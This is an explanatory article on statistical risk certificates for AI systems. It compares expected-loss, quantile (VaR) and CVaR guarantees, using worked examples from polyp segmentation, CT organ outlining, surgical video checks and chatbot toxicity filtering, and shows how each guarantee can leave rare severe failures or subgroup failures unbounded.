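# What expected-loss, quantile and CVaR guarantees each imply about rare severe AI failures

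## What does it mean to certify the loss of an AI system?

Risk control is a branch of statistics that proves upper limits on how badly a predictive system, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, will perform on new cases. Each limit, called a certificate, is based on a sample of cases with known outcomes. The proof requires no assumptions about how the model works inside, so the method suits large neural networks that nobody fully understands.

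A certificate can limit the average loss, a quantile of the loss (value-at-risk, or VaR), or the average of the worst losses (conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, also called expected shortfall). The choice matters most for a system that nearly always works but occasionally fails very badly, because the three limits allow different kinds of rare failure.

### Loss and its distribution

A loss, written L, is a number that scores how bad one output is. For a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss on each image as the share of true polyp pixels that the model leaves unmarked. The loss is 0 if the model marks the whole polyp and 1 if it misses the polyp altogether. For a chatbot, the loss might be the toxicity of a reply as rated by people. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*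 (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points to a public dataset of 2 million online comments, each labeled for toxicity by up to ten annotators. Averaging the labels on a comment gives such a score.

Losses range from 0 (harmless) to a cap B, which is 1 unless stated otherwise. An output is a severe failure if its loss reaches a chosen threshold s. The examples use s = 0.9, so a severe failure in the polyp task means missing at least nine tenths of the polyp. The severe-failure rate p is the probability that the output on a random case is a severe failure.

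A loss measures only what its designer chose to count. The polyp loss ignores healthy tissue that the model marks as polyp, so a model that marked every pixel would have a loss of 0 on every image but be useless to a doctor.

A loss describes a single case. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, reserve the word "risk" for a summary of the losses over a whole population of cases. A certificate limits a risk, not the loss on any particular image or reply.

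Calculating risks from losses requires the loss distribution, which describes how often each value of the loss occurs. Two standard functions represent it. The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the share of cases with a loss of at most x. The quantile function Q(u) takes a share u and gives the smallest loss x for which F(x) is at least u. If all the cases are lined up from lowest to highest loss, Q(u) is the loss of the case a share u of the way along the line.

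Suppose the entire population consists of ten equally likely images, with losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Eight of the ten losses are 0.1 or less, so F(0.1) = 0.8 and Q(0.8) = 0.1. Similarly, Q(0.85) = 0.3 and Q(0.95) = 0.9.

### Mean, VaR and CVaR as weighted averages

All three risks are weighted averages of the quantile function. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, build their whole method on this fact. Choose a weight w(u) for each position in the line, never negative and adding up to 1 in total. The risk is then

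R = ∫₀¹ w(u) Q(u) du.

The measures differ only in the weights:

- The mean, or expected loss, gives every position the same weight, w(u) = 1.
- VaR at level β puts all the weight on the single position u = β, so it equals Q(β), the smallest loss that at least a share β of cases do not exceed.
- CVaR at level β gives no weight to positions before β and the equal weight 1/(1−β) to every position after it. It is the average loss over the worst share 1−β of cases.

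With β = 0.8, the ten images have a mean loss of 0.15, a VaR of 0.1 and a CVaR of 0.6, the average of 0.3 and 0.9. The worst image contributes 0.09 to the mean, 0.45 to the CVaR and nothing to the VaR.

The quantile function never falls as u grows, so CVaR, its average over positions beyond β, is at least VaR, its value at β. CVaR is also at least the mean, and equals it when β = 0.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define CVaR as the average of the losses at or above the VaR, assuming for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps. AI losses often have jumps, since many outputs share a loss of exactly 0 or 1. In the ten-image example at β = 0.85, the worst 15% of cases consists of the image with loss 0.9 and half of the image with loss 0.3. The weighting formula gives (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3)/0.15 = 0.7. Averaging every loss at or above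 the VaR of 0.3 gives 0.6, because it counts the second image in full and so covers 20% of the cases. The two definitions agree when the loss distribution has no jumps, but the weighting formula is the safe one to use when it does.

VaR and CVaR came to machine learning from finance, where the loss is money lost on a portfolio. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev described VaR as already very popular and rewrote CVaR as the minimum of a simple function, which made it practical to optimise. They also noted that stochastic programming had used similar measures earlier. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, in its market-risk rules to capture tail risk. The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, set the level at 97.5%. In machine learning, distribution-free bounds (bounds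 that hold whatever the shape of the loss distribution) existed for the mean and for VaR before 2022. Snell and colleagues then brought the mean, VaR and CVaR into one framework.

### How conformal risk control makes a certificate

A developer has to certify a deployed system's loss from calibration data, which consists of n held-out cases with known losses, because the true loss distribution can't be observed. The average loss on these cases might be low by luck, so a certificate has to leave some margin. For the mean loss, conformal risk control, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, provides a margin that is easy to compute.

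The method needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as λ increases. In the polyp task, the model assigns each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the system marks every pixel whose probability is at least 1−λ. At λ = 0 it marks only the pixels the model is certain belong to a polyp, and at λ = 1 it marks the entire image. The developer picks a target α for the expected loss and then proceeds as follows.

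1. For each calibration image i and each candidate λ, compute the loss Lᵢ(λ) that the system would incur at that setting.
2. For each λ, add up the n losses, add the cap B once, and divide by n+1.
3. Deploy the smallest λ for which the result, (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n+1), is at most α. If no λ qualifies, deploy the most cautious one.

The smallest setting is used because extreme caution is always possible but usually makes the output worthless, as with the system that marks every pixel. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* to argue that a risk close to the target is better than one far below it, because the output is more informative.

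With n = 1,000 images, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses may add up to at most 1,001 × 0.1 − 1 = 99.1. Their average may therefore be at most 0.0991, which is less than a thousandth below α. The margin is larger when there are few cases. If n = 10, the ten losses together may not exceed 0.1, so their average may be at most 0.01. If n is below 9, the test fails even when every loss is zero, because the added B alone pushes the result above 0.1. In general, the method needs at least B/α − 1 calibration cases before it can certify any setting but the most cautious. For a target of 0.001 with B = 1, that means at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999, none may have any loss.

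The added B stands in for the loss on the next case, which the developer cannot see. The proof compares the developer with someone who knows the losses of all n+1 cases, including the new one, at every setting. That person could pick the smallest λ at which the average loss over the n+1 cases is at most α. If the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, its expected loss at that setting equals that average, so it is at most α. Because the developer has to assume the worst value B for the new case, they choose the same setting or a more cautious one. More caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss of the deployed system is also at most α.

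The margin makes the bound only slightly conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and losses that are never negative and have zero probability of jumping at any setting fixed in advance, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n+1). With B = 1, n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the expected loss is therefore between about 0.098 and 0.1. Their polyp experiment pooled images from five public datasets, calibrated on 1,000 of them and measured the loss on the other 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean risk was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. A similar test on finding objects in everyday photographs, with 4,000 calibration images and the same target, gave 0.0996. Both means fall within the theoretical bounds. The spread across the polyp splits is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over draws of the calibration data, not for each draw.

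### What the method assumes

Conformal risk control makes no assumption about the model, but it does make some about the cases and the loss.

The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. Cases may not be exchangeable if a polyp model is calibrated in one hospital and used in another, and they almost certainly aren't if a chatbot's users start hunting for prompts that produce toxic replies. If the developer knows how much more common each type of input has become, Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the calibration losses and keep the guarantee. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) don't assume exchangeability in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*. Their procedure adjusts λ after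 each case and keeps the CVaR of the whole realised sequence near its target, even if an adversary chooses the cases. The excess over the target shrinks like 1/√T after T cases. However, the developer must find out the losses as the system runs, and the guarantee applies to the long run of cases, not to the next one.

The loss must also have a finite upper bound, B, because the calculation uses it. At least one setting must meet the target on every case, such as marking the whole image as polyp when detecting polyps, or refusing every request in the case of a chatbot.

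The assumption most likely to fail unnoticed is that the loss never rises as caution rises. It holds for missed polyp pixels, because marking more pixels cannot increase the number missed. It can fail for a classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes the least confident answers, and if those were right more often than the rest, the error rate among the remaining answers rises. Without the assumption, the method gives no guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses for which the expected loss is arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

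The simplest way to restore the guarantee is to replace the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can be very conservative. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves guarantees that depend on stability instead of monotonicity, where stability means how little the expected loss changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data. For a choice among m settings with n calibration cases, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, find that the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount of order √(log m / n). With 100 settings and 1,000 calibration cases, that amount is about 0.07 before any constant factor, which is large relative to a target of 0.1.

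Chen and colleagues' 2025 chatbot method satisfies the assumption by design. For each prompt, the system draws several candidate replies, and an automatic scorer rates their toxicity. The system keeps the replies that score below a cutoff, and the loss is the worst human rating among them. Lowering the cutoff can only remove replies, so it cannot raise the loss. (A lower cutoff is more cautious here, the reverse of the polyp convention.) If no reply survives, the chatbot declines to answer and the loss is 0. The certificate remains valid even if the automatic scorer disagrees badly with human raters, because the calibration losses come from human ratings. But a bad scorer makes the chatbot less useful, since the system has to discard more good replies to meet the target.

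### Certificates for VaR and CVaR

A VaR certificate can be written as a mean certificate. VaR at level β is at most q exactly when no more than a share 1−β of cases have a loss above q. One can therefore replace the loss L with one that equals 1 if L exceeds q and 0 otherwise, and run conformal risk control with target 1−β. Zollo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that wants at least 92.5% of its chatbot's replies to have a toxicity below 0.05. With 1,000 calibration prompts, conformal risk control allows at most 74 replies above that limit, since (74 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.075 and (75 + 1)/1,001 is just over it. The organisation also wants 95% confidence that the chatbot it deploys meets the requirement, which is a stronger demand and allows fewer replies above the limit.

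CVaR depends on how large the worst losses are, so it cannot be reduced to a yes-or-no loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their method could be extended to CVaR. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) gave a partial answer by applying the method to a transformed loss whose average is never below the CVaR.

Snell and colleagues took a different approach in 2022. They use the sorted calibration losses to compute a curve that lies below the true F everywhere, except with a small probability δ over the draw of the calibration data. When the curve does lie below F, large losses are no more common than it implies, so its quantile function is an upper limit on the true Q. Averaging that limit with the weights for the mean, VaR or CVaR gives a certificate for that measure, and the same curve works for all three.

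CVaR is hard to certify because it gives heavy weight to the highest losses. Suppose all 1,000 calibration losses are 0. We can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of new cases have any loss, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. Those cases could all have loss 1. This possibility adds only 0.003 to a certificate for the mean, but CVaR at level 0.99 gives these cases a weight of 100, so its certificate cannot go below about 0.3.

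The same problem appears in experiments at more ordinary levels of loss. Shi and colleagues calibrated a polyp model for CVaR on 200 images, then compared the CVaR on test images with the target. The average gap was 0.32 for a version of Snell and colleagues' method that concentrates on the tail, and 0.12 for Shi and colleagues' own method. Chen and colleagues' 2025 method aims for tighter bounds, but its proof holds only in the limit of large samples. With 200 images, its bound held in about 84% of runs, which Shi and colleagues count as a failure.

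### Four systems for comparison

The four systems in the table are invented and their loss distributions are known exactly, so none of the differences between them come from calibration. This separates what a measure leaves out from what a small sample misses. The third column describes each system as if it were a polyp model.

| System | Loss distribution | As a polyp model | Severe-failure rate p (s = 0.9) |
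|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 in every case | Misses 4% of every polyp | 0 |
| B | 1 in 4% of cases, otherwise 0 | Misses the whole polyp in 4% of images | 4% |
| C | 0.5 in 8% of cases, otherwise 0 | Misses half the polyp in 8% of images | 0 |
| D | 1 in 1% of cases, 0.2 in 15%, otherwise 0 | Misses the whole polyp in 1% of images and a fifth of it in 15% | 1% |

System B is unrelated to the cap B. System C's rate of zero depends on the threshold. A doctor who counted half a missed polyp as a severe failure would set s = 0.5, and C's rate would then be 8%, the highest of the four.

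## How often can a system with a small certified mean loss fail severely?

Systems A, B, C and D in the table above fail in different ways, but they all have a mean loss of 0.04. (For D, 0.01 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.04.) A certificate for the mean at α = 0.04 is therefore correct for all four, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which system they are getting.

### Markov's bound

The certificate does put some limit on severe failures, through an inequality named after the mathematician Andrey Markov. Every severe failure has a loss of at least s, and every other output has a loss of at least 0. If a share p of cases are severe failures, those cases alone add at least p × s to the mean, and no other case can bring the mean back down. So ps is at most the mean loss, which is at most α, and

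p ≤ α/s.

With α = 0.04 and s = 0.9, at most 4.4% of cases can be severe failures.

No smaller limit follows from the mean alone. A system can have a loss of exactly s in a share α/s of cases and 0 in the rest. Its mean loss is then (α/s) × s = α, so it satisfies the certificate, and its severe-failure rate is exactly α/s. In the running example, this is a polyp model that misses nine tenths of the polyp in 4.4% of images and makes no mistakes in the rest. System B comes close to this worst case, with a rate of 4%. Its rate is lower only because each of its failures has a loss of 1, which adds slightly more to the mean than a loss of 0.9.

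A developer who knows more about the losses can set a tighter limit on how often severe failures occur. Suppose the model always misses a thin rim of the polyp, so that no image has a loss below 0.02. That leaves only 0.02 of the mean for losses above this minimum, and each severe failure exceeds the minimum by at least 0.88. The limit therefore falls to 0.02/0.88, or 2.3%. But the developer has to establish the minimum loss separately, because a mean certificate doesn't imply it.

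Percentages like these look small until the system is busy. At ten million requests a day, the four systems compare as follows.

| System | Mean loss | Severe-failure rate | Expected severe failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.04 | 4% | 400,000 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.04 | 1% | 100,000 |

System B fails severely about five times a second. If its failures are independent, a user who sends 100 requests has a 98% chance of encountering at least one.

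The same bound gives the certified mean needed to make severe failures rare. Guaranteeing an expected ten or fewer severe failures a day requires a rate of at most one in a million, so α must be at most 0.0000009. To certify that α, conformal risk control needs about 1.1 million calibration cases, with practically no loss on any of them.

### The average loss of a subpopulation

A rate of 4% is harder to accept if the failures always fall on the same people. If a group, such as the patients with flat polyps, makes up a fraction m of the population, the overall mean loss is m times the average loss inside the group plus 1−m times the average loss outside it. The second term is never negative and the overall mean is at most α, so the group's average loss is at most α/m.

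The limit α/m is informative only when it is below B, since no loss exceeds B. Under α = 0.04, a group that makes up half of all cases can have an average loss of at most 0.08. For a group of 10% the limit is 0.4, and for a group of 4% it is 1, which is already the maximum loss. If system B fails on exactly the 4% of patients who have flat polyps, it misses every flat polyp and its certificate is still correct. As with Markov's bound, the mean alone gives no tighter limit, because a system could have a loss of α/m throughout the group and 0 everywhere else.

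These are worst cases, but there is good reason to expect that a real system won't spread its errors evenly. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) explains why for an automated check in gallbladder surgery. Before clipping anything, the surgeon is supposed to expose the anatomy well enough to rule out mistaking the bile duct for something else. The system processes the video and either confirms that the surgeon has done so or requests another look. Three experts rated each video, and a majority vote on each of three criteria decided whether the view was good enough. The loss is 1 if the system confirms an insufficient view.

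Some of the insufficient videos were disputed, meaning that one of the three experts would have passed them. Xiang and colleagues calibrated the system in the standard way, with a target of 0.1 for the average rate of false confirmation, and fixed their analysis before downloading the test labels. In the test set, the system wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient videos, or 10.5%, which is close to the target. It wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos, or 20.5%, and 17 of the 199 clear ones, or 8.5%. Because there were so few disputed videos, the 95% confidence interval for their rate is wide, from 9% to 37%. Disputed videos made up 16% of the insufficient ones, so the group bound would have allowed their rate to reach 61% with the overall rate at 0.1.

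The errors concentrate on disputed videos because the system confirms the videos that its model scores highest. The insufficient videos that score highest tend to look nearly good enough, and these are also the ones that divide experts. A better model doesn't necessarily help. If it makes fewer mistakes on clear videos, the average loss falls below the target, and calibration then loosens the threshold until the average is back at 0.1, which adds errors on disputed videos. In the training data, where 27% of insufficient videos were disputed, Xiang and colleagues calculate that cutting the error rate on clear videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed videos from 21% to 29% if the overall rate stays at 10%.

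They also prove that, under a simplified model of how experts vote, reducing the recogniser's noise never lowers its error rate on disputed videos. The evidence from actual recognisers is weaker. Across eleven of them, the rank correlation between accuracy and disputed errors was 0.89, but the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92.

Polyp models show a similar pattern with a loss that isn't just 0 or 1. In *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026) grouped polyp images by polyp size into the smallest 70%, the next 25% and the largest 5%. They calibrated on 400 images with a target loss of 0.1, tested on another 100, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The overall loss averaged 0.083, below the target, but the loss on the worst group, which they imply was the largest polyps, averaged 0.249. (Their text gives 0.319, but the other averages they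 report fit the lower number.) In street scenes filmed from cars, grouped by how much of the picture was road, the overall loss was 0.096 and the worst group's was 0.187.

A certificate that the mean loss is at most 0.1 does not limit the loss on a group that makes up 5% of cases. An average loss of 0.25 on the largest polyps is therefore consistent with the certificate, even though it is about three times the overall loss.

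### Spread over data splits and spread over patients

In the polyp experiment that Angelopoulos and colleagues ran for conformal risk control, the risk had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114 over the 1,000 splits. Each of those 1,000 risks is an average over 781 test images, so the standard deviation measures how much that average changes when different images land in the calibration set. It doesn't show that the model misses about 10% of each patient's polyp, give or take one percentage point. An average over hundreds of images varies little even if the model finds the whole polyp in most images and misses it completely in others.

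In fact one can estimate the spread over images from the spread over splits. Calibration holds the average loss on the 1,000 calibration images close to 0.099. The test average then differs from 0.099 by roughly the difference between two random samples from the same pool. If losses on single images have a standard deviation of σ, that difference has a standard deviation of

σ √(1/1000 + 1/781) ≈ 0.048 σ.

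Setting this equal to 0.0114 gives σ ≈ 0.24, about twenty times the published figure. That is close to 0.3, the largest standard deviation possible for losses between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.1. The standard deviation reaches 0.3 only if the model misses the whole polyp in 10% of images and nothing in the rest. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the polyp model behaves more like system B than system A.

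Measurements on individual images show the same pattern. In *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, Luo and Zhou (2025) used 798 polyp images from five public datasets, with 70% for calibration and 30% for testing in each of 100 random splits. They computed the loss separately for every test image. Under conformal risk control with a target of 0.1, the mean loss was 0.100 and the standard deviation was 0.251. That standard deviation is much too large to be the spread of averages over about 240 images, so it reflects variation between individual images.

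They also report that the share of the polyp the model found differed from the 90% target by an average of 15.7 percentage points per image. Because the model found 90% on average, the images above the target and the images below it each account for half of that difference, or 7.85 points. No image can be more than 10 points above the target, so at least 78.5% of the images must have been above it, which leaves at most 21.5% below it. To account for the other 7.85 points, those images must have fallen short by at least 36.5 points on average. The model therefore missed an average of at least 46% of the polyp in the images that fell short.

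It is unclear how many of those were severe failures at the threshold s = 0.9. Markov's bound gives a limit of 11.1%. Using the standard deviation lowers it only a little. The mean of the squared loss is 0.251² + 0.1² = 0.073, and applying Markov's argument to the squared loss gives a limit of 9.0%.

Luo and Zhou then replaced the single probability cutoff for all images. They corrected the model's probabilities and then marked, in each image, the smallest set of pixels that holds a given share of that image's total probability. The mean loss barely changed, at 0.099, but the standard deviation fell from 0.251 to 0.161. Two systems calibrated to the same target on the same images can therefore have quite different losses for individual patients, and a hospital can't tell from the certified mean which system it has.

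Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, also adapt the cutoff to each image, and they warn that performance can degrade in parts of the input space while the average stays under control. For polyps, though, they too report the standard deviation of the share found across splits (0.021 over 100 splits), a figure that doesn't show whether results on single images are any better.

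### Individual patients in a CT study

Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) give the clearest numbers on severe failures in individual patients, in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control*. Their model outlines 12 organs in abdominal CT scans, and the loss for an organ is the share of its volume that the model leaves out. A single cutoff was too strict for easy organs and too loose for hard ones, and five or six of the 12 exceeded the target. The researchers therefore gave each organ its own cutoff and certificate.

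With cutoffs calibrated on the original research data, the average loss exceeded the target of 0.1 for seven of the 12 organs in a second dataset of 163 clinical scans. The average loss on the duodenum rose from 0.063 to 0.297. Many of the scans in the second dataset came from patients who had had organs partly or wholly removed. Adhikary and colleagues therefore recalibrated on 25 randomly chosen scans from that dataset, measured the losses on the held-out scans, and repeated the process 200 times.

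They compared conformal risk control with the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. The betting bound also certifies the mean loss, but it is stricter because the deployed cutoff must meet the target in at least 90% of calibration draws. Each table entry is for the organ that did worst on that statistic, so one row can mix several organs.

| Statistic over held-out scans (worst organ) | Conformal risk control | Betting bound |
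|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| 95th percentile | 0.175 | 0.043 |
| 99th percentile | 0.922 | 0.092 |
| Largest loss | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Share of scans with a loss above 0.1 | 17.4% | 1.0% |

The 99th percentile in the conformal risk control column shows that, for at least one organ, 1% of the held-out losses were 0.922 or more. These are severe failures at s = 0.9, in which the model missed nearly the whole organ. Yet that organ's mean loss was at least a third below the target, since the highest mean of any organ was 0.066. The worst cases involved the gallbladder and the right kidney.

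This comparison is less decisive than it looks, partly because each organ appears in only 123 to 163 scans. The worst 1% is therefore one or two patients, who recur in most of the 200 draws. The columns also cover different organs. For each rule, Adhikary and colleagues left out any organ where the rule could do no better than mark practically everything. That left nine organs for conformal risk control but only six for the betting bound, and the three extra organs may be harder.

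The betting bound also certifies only the mean loss and does not itself limit the tail. Adhikary and colleagues stress that none of their guarantees applies to each patient's loss. The betting bound produced a lighter tail because it led to more cautious cutoffs, which cut the mean loss from 0.066 to 0.012. By Markov's bound, this lowers the maximum possible rate of severe failures from 7.3% to 1.3%.

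### Pricing severe failures into the loss

A defender of the mean can reply that the problem in all these examples is the loss scale. On the scale used so far, missing 4% of every polyp is as bad as missing one polyp in 25 entirely. A doctor who thinks missing a whole polyp is far worse should give it a far higher loss, and the systems will then have different mean losses.

This is right. If the developer keeps a loss of 1 for every severe failure and divides all smaller losses by 100, the mean loss falls to 0.0004 for A and C and to 0.0103 for D, and stays at 0.04 for B. A and C now meet a target of 0.001, while B and D do not. Since each severe failure has a loss of 1, the certificate also limits the severe-failure rate to 0.1%. More caution still never raises the loss, so conformal risk control works as before, although a steeper scale needs more calibration cases. In the extreme, the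 developer can set the loss to 1 for severe failures and 0 for everything else. The mean then equals p, so the certificate limits p directly. But it no longer limits milder failures, so a model that missed half of every polyp would pass.

The reply is strongest for an operator who cares about total harm. If a loss of 0.04 really is one twenty-fifth as harmful as a loss of 1, and harms to different people add up, then A and B each do about 400,000 units of harm over ten million requests, and the operator has no reason to prefer either. Someone who still prefers A must either reject these loss values or deny that harms to different people add up. Denying that they add up seems quite reasonable to medical patients when the failure is a missed cancer, because slightly better outlines for 24 other people don't make up for one person's missed polyp.

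Conformal risk control also requires the loss to have a finite cap B. For a loss with no natural cap, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest squashing it with, for example, the inverse tangent, and say that controlling the squashed risk may be enough in practice. That may well not be enough for rare disasters. The inverse tangent of 10 is 1.47 and that of 1,000 is 1.57, so a harm a hundred times as large counts for only 7% more. Squashing therefore removes most of the difference in loss that the reply depends on.

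Assigning a higher loss to severe failures also doesn't control which groups suffer them. Under the rescaled target of 0.001, a group that makes up 0.1% of cases can still fail severely every time. A developer who knows which groups to worry about can give those groups more weight instead. Combes and colleagues certified a weighted average of the three size groups, in which the largest polyps had a weight of 0.65 even though they made up only 5% of the images. The bound on a group's average loss then divides by the group's weight instead of its share of cases, so the largest polyps' average loss can be at most 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15, whereas the ordinary certificate gave no limit.

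In their experiment the worst group's loss fell from 0.249 to 0.117, but the system became much more cautious, with an overall loss of 0.033 against a target of 0.1. One image of a very large polyp now counted 13 times, which raised the cap B to about 13 and increased the calibration margin. In the street scenes the worst group's loss fell from 0.187 to 0.101, but the regions the system marked grew from about 3 to nearly 7 times the true size.

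Xiang and colleagues had less success with weights. On their development data, standard calibration wrongly confirmed about 21% of disputed videos. Counting each of those errors 5 or 11 times as heavily as an error on a clear video lowered the rate only to between 16% and 19%, still above the 10% target. Giving the disputed videos their own limit, alongside limits for the other groups they wanted to protect, did work. On the test videos, false confirmations of disputed views fell from 8 of 39 to 2, but the share of good views that the system confirmed in time also fell, from 35% to 10%.

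## What does a quantile bound leave open beyond the quantile?

How well a mean certificate limits severe failures depends on the losses the developer assigns to them. A quantile certificate doesn't require the developer to assign those losses. The developer chooses a level β and a loss q that outputs should rarely exceed, and certifies that VaR at level β is at most q. This means losses above q occur in at most a fraction 1−β of cases. For example, with q = 0.1 and β = 0.95, a polyp model misses more than a tenth of the polyp in at most 5% of images.

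### Why the size of the excess drops out

This reading follows from the definition of VaR as the smallest loss x for which F(x), the share of cases with a loss of at most x, is at least β. If F(q) is at least β, then q meets this condition, so VaR is at most q. Conversely, if VaR is at most q, then F(q) is at least β, because F never falls as x grows. VaR is therefore at most q exactly when no more than a share 1−β of cases have a loss above q.

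The yes-or-no loss from earlier equals 1 if L exceeds q and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of cases above q, so these three conditions are the same:

VaR_β(L) ≤ q ⇔ P(L > q) ≤ 1−β ⇔ E[1{L > q}] ≤ 1−β.

A quantile bound is equivalent to a bound on the mean of a coarser loss, which is 1 when the original loss exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this equivalence to extend conformal risk control from means to quantiles.

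The coarser loss is 1 for an image whether the model misses 11% of the polyp or all of it. Every loss above q could rise to the cap, and the system would still meet its limit. Snell and colleagues describe VaR as the maximum loss after setting aside a share 1−β of cases as outliers. Setting them aside makes sense if the extreme losses are mostly labelling mistakes, but much less sense if they are the failures the buyer is worried about.

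The bound controls severe failures only if q is below the severity threshold s. In that case every severe failure has a loss above q, so the severe-failure rate p is at most 1−β. If q is at or above s, the bound puts no limit on p, because every output could have a loss of exactly q and so be a severe failure.

The certificate also doesn't restrict losses up to q. A model that misses a tenth of the polyp in 95% of images and the whole polyp in the other 5% satisfies the certificate with q = 0.1. Its mean loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, the highest the certificate allows.

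The quantile bound limits the mean rate at which the loss exceeds q, so the rate can be higher within a subpopulation, as with other mean bounds. In a group that makes up a share m of all cases, the loss can exceed q in at most a share (1−β)/m of the group's cases. At the 95% level, that is a quarter of the cases in a group of 20%, and every case in a group of 5% or less.

### System B at the 95% level

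System B has a loss of 0 in 96% of cases, so its 95% VaR is 0, the same as for a system that never fails. If each of its failures caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the mean loss would rise from 0.04 to 40, but the 95% VaR would still be 0.

The other three systems have a higher 95% VaR, at 0.04 for A, 0.2 for D and 0.5 for C. A buyer who ranked the four by 95% VaR would put B first, although it has the most severe failures, and C last, although it has none at s = 0.9.

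What saves B is that its failure rate is below 5%. The table varies the rate and keeps the loss at 1 per failure.

| Failure rate | Mean loss | 95% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5.1% | 0.051 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

Cutting the failure rate from 4% to 0.1% prevents 39 of every 40 failures but does not change the VaR. Neither does cutting it from 50% to 5.1%, which prevents about nine in ten. Yet cutting it from 5.1% to 5% takes the VaR from its maximum to zero. A developer whose only goal is to meet the VaR limit has no reason to make a system safer once its failure rate has fallen to 5%.

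The jump also makes the choice of level decisive. System B has a VaR of 0 at the 96% level and 1 at any higher level. A vendor who knows how often a system fails can pick a level that hides the failures, so the buyer should set the level before seeing any results.

Near the jump, a single calibration case can move the certified bound from 0 to 1. With 1,000 cases and a 95% level, conformal risk control allows 49 losses above q, since (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.05. If 49 of the cases are failures with a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the developer can certify q = 0, but with one more failure the lowest q they can certify is 1.

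### Combining parts that each have a certificate

Suppose a hospital uses two copies of system B on every patient, each for a different image, and adds the two losses. If the copies fail independently, neither fails in 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of cases, so at least one fails in 7.84%. Both fail in 0.16%. Since 7.84% is more than 5% and 0.16% is less, the 95% VaR of the summed loss is 1. Each copy alone has a 95% VaR of 0, so adding the individual VaRs does not give an upper limit on the VaR of the total.

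Mean losses don't have this problem, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means (here 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08), whether or not the copies fail independently.

The mathematics of financial risk has a name for the property that VaR lacks. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a measure of risk should satisfy and called a measure "coherent" if it satisfies all of them. In terms of losses, they are:

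- Subadditivity: the risk of a summed loss is at most the sum of the separate risks.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Monotonicity: if one system's loss is at least as high as another's in every case, its risk is at least as high too.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.

VaR satisfies the last three properties but not the first, subadditivity. Embrechts and Wang call this the key property that separates coherent measures, such as expected shortfall (CVaR), from VaR. The 95% CVaR is 0.8 for each copy of B and about 1.03 for their sum, which is below the 1.6 from adding the two CVaRs.

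Because VaR is not subadditive, using it to compare designs can favor the wrong one. Suppose that the two copies always fail on the same patients. The summed loss is then 2 in 4% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its 95% VaR is 0. The pair that fails together is therefore safer by this measure than the independent pair, although it fails on both images 25 times as often. Heath said in a talk, also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, that VaR can likewise discourage banks from diversifying. He added that a firm can't use VaR to divide an overall risk limit among its activities.

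An AI system assembled from certified components can fail much more often than any one of them. Suppose it has ten components that each fail in 4% of cases, so each has a 95% VaR of 0, the best possible value. If the components fail independently, at least one fails in 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 33.5% of cases. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that uses one component for ten steps, if its errors at different steps are independent.

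The certificates can still be combined if the levels are strict enough. The total loss can exceed the sum of the components' limits only if at least one component exceeds its own limit. So the share of cases in which the total exceeds that sum is at most the sum of the shares in which each component exceeds its limit, whether or not their failures are independent. For the two copies of B, this gives a bound of 8%, close to the true 7.84%. To guarantee 95% for a system of ten components, the developer can certify each one at 99.5%, which raises the minimum number of calibration cases per component from 19 to 199.

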